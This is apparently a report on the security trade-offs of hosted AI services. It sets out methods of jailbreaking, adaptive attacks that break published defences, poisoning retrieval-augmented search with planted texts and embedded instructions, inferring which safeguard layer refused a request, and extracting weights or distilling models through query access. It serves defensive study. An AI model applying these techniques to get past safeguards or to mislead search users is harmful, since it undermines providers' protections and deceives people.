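A provider can screen the examples that users upload for fine-tuning. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service had screening systems at the time, while Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening can still miss harmful data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless-looking preference data, which marks the better of two answers, can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. The paper recommends testing the model after fine-tuning as well as checking the data, and acknowledges that commercial services may have further safeguards that its experiments did not cover, such as human review.

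A provider has options here that a publisher of weights lacks. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that work during fine-tuning or repair a model afterwards need someone in control of the process. A provider can cap customers' training time, test the resulting model and refuse to serve it. Under such limits, some defences that failed against a determined attacker might be good enough, given the better results against weak attacks. The classifier guards also sit outside the retrained model, so the customer's examples don't change them. But *HyperSafe* warns that general-purpose filters may miss failures specific to one fine-tuned model.

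OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost access on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can't start new training, but they can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. Tessl links the closure to newer models that need less fine-tuning, so the closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI judges the security risk.

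### Refusals that identify the layer

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats for a refusal. When a classifier blocks, the stop reason is "refusal". A request that fails the input checks returns error code 400. When the model itself refuses, the refusal is ordinary text, but on Claude Fable 5 it can also carry the stop reason "refusal".

An attacker who knows which layer blocked a request can concentrate on that layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that they could see which layer had blocked a request to Claude Opus 4 and could infer it for GPT-5. On their own test system, an attack that used this information succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 33% for an attack prepared on a substitute system. The two attacks differed in other ways, so the information may explain only part of the gap.

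They recommend making all refusals look alike. They also suggest running every check even after one has blocked the request, so that the response time reveals nothing. This would use extra computation on requests the service will refuse anyway.

Customers would also lose something. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* still advises them to read the policy category of a refusal and, for most categories, retry the request on another Claude model. Software can retry automatically only if it can recognise a refusal, and the software's publisher may want to know whether their own instructions are causing refusals. A single marker for all refusals would still allow automatic retries but make the cause of a refusal harder to find.

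### The case for publishing

Hosting gives the provider control but makes customers depend on its decisions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini it lists only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions shut down the same day. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asked whether money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. OpenAI may sell some customers continued access, but someone with a downloaded model can keep running it without the provider's permission.

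Kuo and colleagues showed that the safeguards of published models are weak, but they also list customisation, privacy and open research among the benefits of publishing. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models because they had the weights. Outsiders can test hosted models too, as McKenzie and colleagues did, but only through the interface and only while the provider keeps them available. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, researchers who wanted to keep using it through the API had to request access.

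How much these benefits matter relative to the risk depends mainly on what the model could help someone do without its refusals. Publishing the weights of a model that answers questions about sport adds little danger. If a model could give real help with a weapon capable of mass killing, one person with an unguarded copy might be enough to cause a disaster, and nobody could recall that copy. Even then, keeping one model hosted helps only until somebody publishes an equally capable one, and Hossain and colleagues put the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

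## How does query access help someone find new adversarial statements?

Hardening prepares a model for the attacks its developer thought of. Someone with query access can look for others by sending a statement, reading the reply and trying a changed version. The difficulty of this search depends mainly on how much each reply reveals and how many attempts the attacker can make.

### Learning from a reply

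Suppose a tester wants to know how easily a hosted passage-reading model can be misled. The question is again which quarterback was 38, and the confidence scores are made up. With the original passage, the service answers "John Elway" with a confidence of 0.91. The tester adds a false sentence about another quarterback. The answer stays the same, but the confidence falls to 0.84. The tester now knows that the sentence helped and can build on it. If the next change raises the confidence to 0.90, the tester drops that change.

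If the service returns only the answer, all three replies read "John Elway". The tester can't tell the helpful change from the unhelpful one and learns nothing until some version produces a different answer.

This kind of signal can make a search much shorter, as it would for a thief opening a combination lock. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, so trying them one by one takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve the dials separately in at most 40 attempts. The words of a sentence affect one another, unlike the dials, so a search for adversarial statements usually gains less from the signal. Jia and Liang's word-by-word attack, described earlier, relied on the same kind of signal.

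Hiding the confidence doesn't always hide the signal. If the model picks its words partly at random, the tester can send the same passage many times and count how often "John Elway" comes back. Such counts are imprecise. To separate 0.91 from 0.84 by two standard errors, the tester needs roughly this many repeats of each version:

`n ≈ 4 × (0.91 × 0.09 + 0.84 × 0.16) / (0.91 − 0.84)² ≈ 177`

That takes about 350 queries instead of two and fills the provider's log with nearly identical requests. Counting answers helps only if the model's answers to the same input vary.

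Jailbreak research shows the same pattern. In a 2026 survey, Feiyue Xu, Hongsheng Hu and colleagues attribute the success of one large group of attacks to exposed scores, which give highly informative feedback and make the search efficient. But attackers can manage without scores, since text alone lets them distinguish a flat refusal from a vague or half-useful answer. Of the 34 attack methods in the survey's overview, 28 don't need the target's weights, and 24 use repeated feedback from the target.

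### The arithmetic of repetition

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failures can keep trying. Solving the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for n gives the number of independent attempts needed for an overall chance q, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

`n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)`

For even odds (q = 0.5) and a small p, this is about 0.693 / p.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time to even odds at one attempt per second |
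|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 1.9 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 3 million | 8 days |

A guard that stops 99.99% of attempts therefore has about an even chance of failing at least once against a program that runs for two hours. If the failure rate per attempt is 100 times lower, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts. This helps, but a patient attacker may still be able to make that many. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts without changing the total needed.

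If a service receives a million hostile requests and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the provider should expect about 100 successes. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system. At that rate, it would take about 137,000 independent attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one serious jailbreak. One success is too few to estimate the rate well, so the number of attempts needed could be several times higher or lower.

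### Where independence fails

The formula can overstate how much repetition helps. Many classifier guards are deterministic, meaning they give the same input the same score each time. If such a guard blocks a request, it will block every exact copy until the provider changes the guard.

Related attempts also tend to fail together. Suppose that 99% of an attacker's prompts never work and the other 1% work once in 100 attempts. The average success rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the table. But if the attacker picks one prompt at random and repeats it 6,900 times, the chance of success is only about 1%, because that prompt probably never works. The attacker gets the 50% chance in the table only by using a new prompt each time.

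Learning from feedback has the opposite effect, because p rises during the search and the formula then overestimates the number of attempts. A provider that measures one failure in 10,000 on a fixed list of attacks has therefore measured p at the start of such a search.

### Preparing an attack on another model

An attacker can download a model with published weights, find a statement that works on it and send the service only the finished text. On their own copy they can compute gradients and make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and none of this appears in the provider's log. If the statement also works on the hosted model, it has transferred.

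Adversarial statements can transfer between models because different models learn from similar text and share some weaknesses. Transfer makes each attempt on the service more likely to succeed. Suppose one in 20 of the statements an attacker develops on a copy also works on the hosted model. If the statements succeed or fail independently, trying 14 gives the attacker about an even chance that at least one works. They often won't be independent, since statements tuned on the same copy may share the same flaw.

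Results vary with the models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, cite earlier work in which attacks reached 92.4% success on an open Llama 2 model, and attacks transferred from another open model reached 65.1% success on ChatGPT-4. Those models are all several generations old. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues described earlier, an attack prepared on a substitute system did worse than one that used feedback from the target.

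In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) built a standard test from published jailbreak techniques. They couldn't always reproduce the published success rates, partly because attacks tuned on one model or family don't always work well on others. They excluded models that had helped create the attacks, since those models would be at an unfair disadvantage. One such model was included by mistake, and they warn that its result may look worse than it should.

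An attacker with an open model has no copy of the provider's private classifier guards, so a statement that works on the open model may still fail at a guard. The attacker can start with that statement and adjust it by querying the service.

Distractors may not need a substitute model at all, since one of Jia and Liang's attacks worked without consulting any model.

### Spreading the cost of a search

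A jailbreak that works for one question has to pay for itself with one answer. A universal jailbreak spreads the cost of the search over every question it works on. If the search costs S, each use costs c and the attacker asks m questions, then the cost per answer is:

`cost per answer = S / m + c`

If the search takes seven hours and each use takes one minute, a single answer takes 421 minutes of work, but an attacker who asks 100 questions spends an average of 5.2 minutes per answer.

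The number of questions matters because a dangerous project usually raises many. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) defines universal jailbreaks as those that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. A one-off toxic reply is a much smaller failure.

Attackers can also share what they find. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, S is close to zero for everyone else until the provider repairs the service. In the meantime, the provider has to deal with people who could never have found the jailbreak themselves.

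### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks and report the share that succeed. In terms of the training objective described earlier, this measures an average over a few known members of the set A(x). An adaptive attacker instead searches A(x) for the worst member, which is the attack that works best against that particular defence.

Attacks can succeed far more often when attackers adapt them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of these defences had first been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

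| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
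| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Known attacks from a fixed, standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three. A low success rate for fixed attacks was therefore almost no evidence that a defense would resist adaptive ones.

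Knowing how the MELON defence worked raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%. A provider that keeps its design private therefore gets some protection, but not enough to rely on, since most attacks succeeded even without that knowledge.

The figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed against a hosted service. Ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the model processes, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly defences against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also considered three levels of attacker access, and their automated attack on the detectors had access to each one's confidence score. An attacker would not have that information if the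 provider hid its guards' scores.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while in every case at least one person succeeded. This shows that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still have weaknesses that people will find. It doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, because the comparison was with hundreds of people together.

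Nasr and colleagues repeatedly got past combinations of detectors with attacks that adapted to them, so Luo and Han's combinations would probably stop fewer attacks by a determined attacker than they did in testing. How many fewer is unknown because the two teams tested different combinations. Nasr and colleagues still recommend including detectors in a defence because they are easy to add and stop less skilled attackers.

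The failure of training on examples fits the earlier evidence on unfamiliar attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that training made image models meaningfully resistant only when developers searched again for the strongest attack at each training step, and then only to the kinds of attack they searched.

### What a single-request benchmark measures

Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues is a careful example from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes standard tests for AI systems. The team chose 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. They sent these to eight models with published weights, then sent versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The results cover 11 techniques.

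Their main measure, the resilience gap, is the drop in the share of safe replies:

`resilience gap = safe replies to plain requests − safe replies to rewritten requests`

With jailbreaks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. Testing the same requests with and without jailbreaks separates the jailbreaks' effect from a model's ordinary failures. This matters most in the categories that models usually refuse. For violent crime, unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so testing plain requests alone would have missed most of the problem.

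The models varied widely around the average. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies to the rewritten requests than to the plain ones. These three may have recognised the jailbreaks, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automatic judge may have failed to understand their replies. The benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right.

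The judge is a serious weakness. On human-labelled replies, it marked 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a model that gave only safe replies would then score 37.9% unsafe, about twice the reported average. The judge probably does better on plain refusals than on the labelled set, but its errors could still vary between models and attacks. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

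The choice of judge can greatly change how harmful a model appears. In a small study, Niloy and Rahaman ran 250 fixed prompts once each on seven models. One judge rated 40.8% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B as harmful, and 16.8% of those from the older Llama-3-8B. A second judge rated 18.4% and 17.2% as harmful. The large difference between the models came from a fault in the first judge. Niloy and Rahaman had not checked either judge against human ratings, so neither pair of figures is reliable.

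The MLCommons benchmark doesn't test most of what an attacker gains from query access. Each request is a single message with no earlier conversation, and nobody revises an attack after seeing the reply. The success rate is also an average over all the techniques, while an attacker can choose the most effective one. The average rate of unsafe replies ranged from 12.0% to 35.7% across the groups of techniques.

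An attacker can also try every technique in turn. If 11 techniques each had an independent 18.65% chance of working on a given request, the chance that at least one worked would be about 90%. If they all worked only on the same few requests, the chance would stay near 19%. The published averages don't show where the true chance lies between these two figures, and neither figure accounts for an attacker who learns from failures.

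Hosted models with private weights are also missing from this first version. MLCommons could protect its prompts more easily with open models, and some providers' terms may forbid hostile testing. The results for the eight models are therefore weak evidence about services with classifier guards, which Maple and colleagues expect to do better. The first version also excludes multi-turn conversations and models that use tools.

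### How long experts need

AISI measures resistance to attackers who adapt. Its staff pose as attackers, work with developers who want their safeguards tested, and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. The main comparison in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is between two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, one of the areas that developers guard most heavily, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

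Part of this difference arose because the expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, so somebody else had done most of the searching. Breaking the second system required a new jailbreak. The comparison shows that the second system's developer had blocked the easy attacks, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't measure how long either system would last against an attacker starting from nothing. Davies calls the time taken a rough measure, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

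AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It reports that the forbidden information they extract is about as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. More reassuringly, Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks made a model's answers to difficult science questions much worse. The attacks and tests differed, so both findings may be right.

The improvement is also uneven. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A universal jailbreak is universal only within a class of requests, so a provider can truthfully report strong resistance in one class when its model has little in another.

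More capable models are not much harder to break. AISI used data from a public attack contest to compare models' scores on a scientific reasoning test with their resistance to attack. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes improvements in resistance mainly to developers' effort on safeguards, including separate classifiers. A provider that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume it will resist attacks better.

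Later results don't show a clear rise in the time needed. In spring 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six hours aren't directly comparable to the seven hours of the year before, because this test concerned a different kind of misuse.

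Penligent, a vendor that summarised OpenAI's GPT-5.6 documentation on its blog, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the model's July 2026 launch. AISI developed some within hours, but it had extensive grey-box access that ordinary customers don't have.

Hours of expert work are a poor measure of an attack that a program can carry out. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated search that found universal jailbreaks by seeing only whether the guard blocked each request. The search used about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It took months to develop, and the accounts it used were exempt from bans.

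## Can outsiders plant adversarial statements in the text the service reads?

To mislead other people, an attacker has to put a statement in a passage the model will read when those people ask questions. On the sports publisher's website, that passage could come from three places.

- **The visitor:** A visitor pastes in a match report and asks about it. If the visitor added a false sentence, the wrong answer mostly harms its author. The exception is a visitor who copied the report from someone else's page without checking it.
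- **The publisher's archive:** Software searches the publisher's own documents. Anyone who can add to them, such as a freelance writer, can mislead every visitor who asks a related question.
- **The open web:** The service searches pages that strangers wrote. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, list editing Wikipedia, posting fake news and running a malicious website as ways in.

With the archive and the web, the victim asked an honest question and had no part in choosing the text.

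### How a planted text reaches the answer

Engineers call the combination of search and model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually works in four steps.

1. Software splits the documents into short passages. An encoder, a small model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too.
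3. The software scores how similar each passage is to the question and keeps the k highest-scoring passages. In many services a second model, the reranker, then reads the question alongside each candidate and reorders them.
4. The software gives the chosen passages and the question to the main model, which writes the answer.

One common similarity score multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose the quarterback question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the genuine passage about John Elway (0.6, 0.8), a passage about the stadium (1, 0) and a planted passage about Jeff Dean (0.7, 0.7). The genuine passage scores 0.96, the stadium passage 0.80 and the planted passage 0.98. If k is 2, the model reads the planted passage and the genuine one. The score measures relevance, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

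A planted text works only if the search retrieves it for the question and it changes the answer. Zou and colleagues tested texts that met only one of these conditions. The search always retrieved texts that merely repeated the question, but they produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that could change the answer but were never retrieved succeeded 2% of the time.

The two conditions multiply:

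`P(answer changed) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changed, given retrieved)`

If the search retrieves a planted text for 60% of the relevant questions, and the model follows it in half of those cases, the text changes 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the answers. Out of 1,000 visitors who ask such a question, about 300 get the attacker's answer. A defence can reduce either factor. If better source checks cut retrieval to 10%, only about 50 visitors get the attacker's answer, even though the model still follows the planted text in half of the cases where it is retrieved.

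### False statements and embedded instructions

A planted text can corrupt an answer with a false statement, such as the claim that Jeff Dean was the 38-year-old quarterback. It can also contain an embedded instruction, which is text written to redirect the model, such as a command to recommend a betting site whatever the question was.

Resisting a false statement takes a different skill from resisting an embedded instruction. The model is supposed to use retrieved text as evidence, so to resist a false statement it has to judge which evidence is right. To resist an instruction, it only has to recognise that a web page has no authority to give one. A model that never follows instructions from a web page can still repeat a false claim about Jeff Dean from that page. Training against distractors teaches a model to choose between competing answers, so it may not help against an instruction that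 doesn't offer one.

Filters show a similar split. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on three open models. With no defence, embedded instructions succeeded about 50% of the time and plain false statements about 88%. A filter called RAGDefender cut the success rate to about 1% for embedded instructions but only to 86% for false statements. Another defence, TrustRAG, cut both rates to between 7 and 8%, so a single defence can sometimes handle both attacks. These results concern filters, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

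Embedded instructions can also be accidental. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless text left in documents, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, which a model mistakes for instructions.

### Checking the result from an ordinary account

Hosting lets an outsider test whether planted text works. The outsider publishes a page, asks the service a question from an ordinary account and reads the answer. If the page had no effect, the outsider can rewrite it and ask again, using the kind of feedback described in the previous section. Each test appears in the provider's log as an ordinary question. An outsider could not run this test on a private system that searches private documents.

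Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tried planting statements in the text read by ten live search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity. They wrote 27 articles on three topics, each containing distinctive phrases or numbers as markers, and posted them on nine public platforms. The services cited the articles in 17.5% of the 1,004 answers collected over the following week and repeated a marker in 7.5%.

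The results depended heavily on the topic. For a concept the researchers had invented, the services cited the articles about it in 62.9% of answers and repeated a marker in 32.2%, counting from the day each service first cited one of the articles. These figures happen to be close to the 60% and 30% in the example above, though a citation is only a rough sign of retrieval. For a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. Google, quoted by ProPublica, explained one bad result by saying that uncommon search terms may have little good material to match.

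The experiment therefore shows only that new claims can get into answers when little else has been written on the subject. Liu and colleagues don't claim that an outsider can overturn a well-documented fact such as Elway's age.

Feedback from the web is also slow. In the main experiment, services that cited the articles took between 24 hours and more than five days. The researchers got their fastest result by paying a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm delivered 13 posts within 28 minutes, and Doubao, a Chinese service, cited one of them within the next hour. Even at that speed, an attacker can make far fewer attempts than with a program that sends a jailbreak prompt every second.

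In a similar test reported in eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain claimed on his own website to be a champion hot-dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. But chatbots sometimes assess the credibility of the sources behind a claim, according to an information-literacy expert in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

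### Experiments on poisoned collections

Researchers have more control when they build their own search system and poison its documents. PoisonedRAG was the first attack of this kind to aim for a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. To test it, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in collections of millions and tried 100 questions on each collection. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted only one text per question.

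| Experiment | Texts in the collection | Planted per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, Wikipedia (NQ questions) | 2.7 million | 5 | 97% |
| Zou and colleagues, Wikipedia (HotpotQA questions) | 5.2 million | 5 | 99% |
| Zou and colleagues, web pages | 8.8 million | 5 | 91% |
| Qian, part of the NQ collection | 361,000 | 1 | 57.5% |
| Qian, web pages | 8.8 million | 1 | 54.8% |

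A large collection offers little protection, because the planted text competes only with the few passages relevant to the question. In Qian's smaller collection, the planted text was among the top ten results for 84.6% of questions. If the attack worked only in those cases, it changed the answer in about 68% of them (57.5 / 84.6).

PoisonedRAG's figures come from a setting that favored the attacker. The search returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the planted passages could fill every place. Training against distractors would be of limited use here because the model may have no correct answer to find. In the training that Rosenthal and colleagues described, the passage still contained the correct answer next to the false one.

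Planted texts succeed less often when genuine passages are also present. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added more correct texts to the NQ collection, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. The strongest attack on the enlarged collection still succeeded 50% of the time, down from 88%.

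An attack's success also depends on the search software. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on NQ questions with GPT-4o. The attack succeeded on 88% of questions with a simple search, but on 13% when the system split documents into passages and used a reranker, as many real services do. A new attack designed for this fuller system succeeded on 92%. As with jailbreaks, the old attack's failure was little evidence that an adapted one would fail. But the new attack needed either substitute models similar to those in the target system or access to the reranker's scores, which a hosted service can keep private.

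In most of these tests the attacker knew the exact question, but real users word their questions in many ways. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for retrieval alone, planting five texts per question in a small collection of 5,183 scientific documents. For long questions, an attacker who knew two of the significant words got a planted text into the top ten results 39.5% of the time. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5%. An attacker who can guess the subject may therefore not need the exact wording, at least in a small collection.

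### Restricting the sources

A customer with its own document store can limit who may add to it, which stops outsiders but not a dishonest employee. A provider whose service reads the web could accept text only from established sites. Liu and colleagues found that this is a weak test, because established sites often publish whatever their users write. For each service they studied, between six and ten of the ten most-cited sites let ordinary users post.

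The choice of site affects how much effort an attacker needs. In five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the services often cited always appeared before its counterpart on a less favoured site. The most successful of the less favoured sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog drew no citation within a week. Germain's page, however, was on his own website. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to recent user posts and limiting how much any one site contributes, but they haven't tested either measure. A limit could also worsen answers to narrow questions that depend on a specialised source.

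A provider can also filter passages by their wording. Sung and colleagues rejected passages that contained nearly all of a question's significant words. They chose this rule to match an attack that repeats the whole question in the planted text, and it removed those texts. Stricter versions can discard many useful passages, since these often repeat words from the question too.

### Comparing documents with one another

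If five passages make the same odd claim in much the same words, they may have one author. TrustRAG looks for such clusters and also has the model assess the evidence. In tests by Chen and colleagues on HotpotQA, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against TrustRAG about 2% of the time. A newer attack with more varied texts succeeded 29% of the time, or 36% when the attacker had white-box access to the search model. An attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded against TrustRAG 69% of the time in their own tests on NQ questions with GPT-4o.

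Some other defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the attacker controls a limited share of the passages. One of them, ReliabilityRAG, did not reduce the newer attack's success rate, which was about 92% with the defence and 91% without it. The attacker had again planted as many texts as the search returned, so there may have been too few legitimate passages to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the standard NQ collection stayed highly effective however many passages the system retrieved. Adding correct documents to the collection helped much more.

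Qian cut the success rate of the single-text attack to 25.6% by combining defences on the search and the model, but answers took six times as long.

### Separating data from instructions

Developers can mark retrieved text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This defends against embedded instructions but not against false statements, because the model still uses the marked text as information. It is also unreliable against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break a number of defences, including Spotlighting, which marks outside text in this way.

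### Showing where an answer came from

Victims normally don't see the passage that misled them. If the service displays its source, a careful reader can judge it. In the hot-dog case, such a reader could have noticed that the only evidence for the title was the champion's own website.

The display has to be accurate, though. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI search engines named the wrong news source 60% of the time. Current services may do better. Even with a correct link, readers can't check a page that has been deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after the eleventh day, and several services kept citing them over the next four days.

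## Can users copy the model through its answers?

A competitor who copies the model wants large numbers of its good answers, whereas the attackers described so far want a wrong or forbidden one. Copying can mean calculating some of the model's weights from the numbers that an interface returns, or training another model to give similar answers. Researchers have calculated only a small part of a commercial model's weights with the first method. The second method never yields the original weights, but it can pass on useful abilities. American providers accused several Chinese companies of using it in 2026.

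### Calculating weights from scores

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered weights from services that customers were paying to use. Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The last layer multiplies h by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

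`z = W h`

The server turns the scores z into probabilities. The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden width, is much smaller than the number of scores. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might have a hidden width of 1,000.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). An outsider sees only the right-hand column below.

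| Hidden vector | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 2, 4 |

The third score is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Two numbers therefore determine all four, which shows that the hidden width is two. With a real model, the attacker collects more lists of scores than the suspected width and uses software to count how many are linearly independent. The count stops rising when it reaches the hidden width.

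The same lists reveal W, but only up to a change of coordinates. For example, if every number in h were twice as large and every weight in W half as large, the scores would be the same, so a user can't tell from them which version the provider uses.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, to steer a model's wording. By raising different tokens into that top group, the researchers could read the full list of scores a few tokens at a time. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

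OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The paper's simplest remedy is to stop letting customers raise token scores. A milder one is to block requests that use both features together. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible, and it also blocks customers who had an honest use for the combination.

The last layer can't answer questions without the layers before it, so the attack never produced a working copy. The models involved are also long out of date.

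### Training an imitation

Distillation needs only the answer text. The copier collects questions, sends them to the original model, saves the replies and discards the poor ones. The copier then trains another model, called the student, to make each saved answer y more probable for its question x:

`loss = −log P_student(y | x)`

If the student gives "John Elway" a probability of 0.45, the loss is 0.80, and it falls to 0.11 once training has raised the probability to 0.9.

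The original model can also help less directly, by grading the student's own attempts or writing exercises for it. The reasoning it writes out before an answer is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach that answer. The student's final abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

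Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The company does object to copying that breaks its terms of service.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly tried to copy Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out tasks with many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

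Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Other providers reported similar activity that month. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers to get round its controls.

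OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a July campaign that targeted the reasoning OpenAI hides from users, which the company calls protected reasoning. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. The copiers got OpenAI's models to write out the protected reasoning in readable form, and did not break the encryption.

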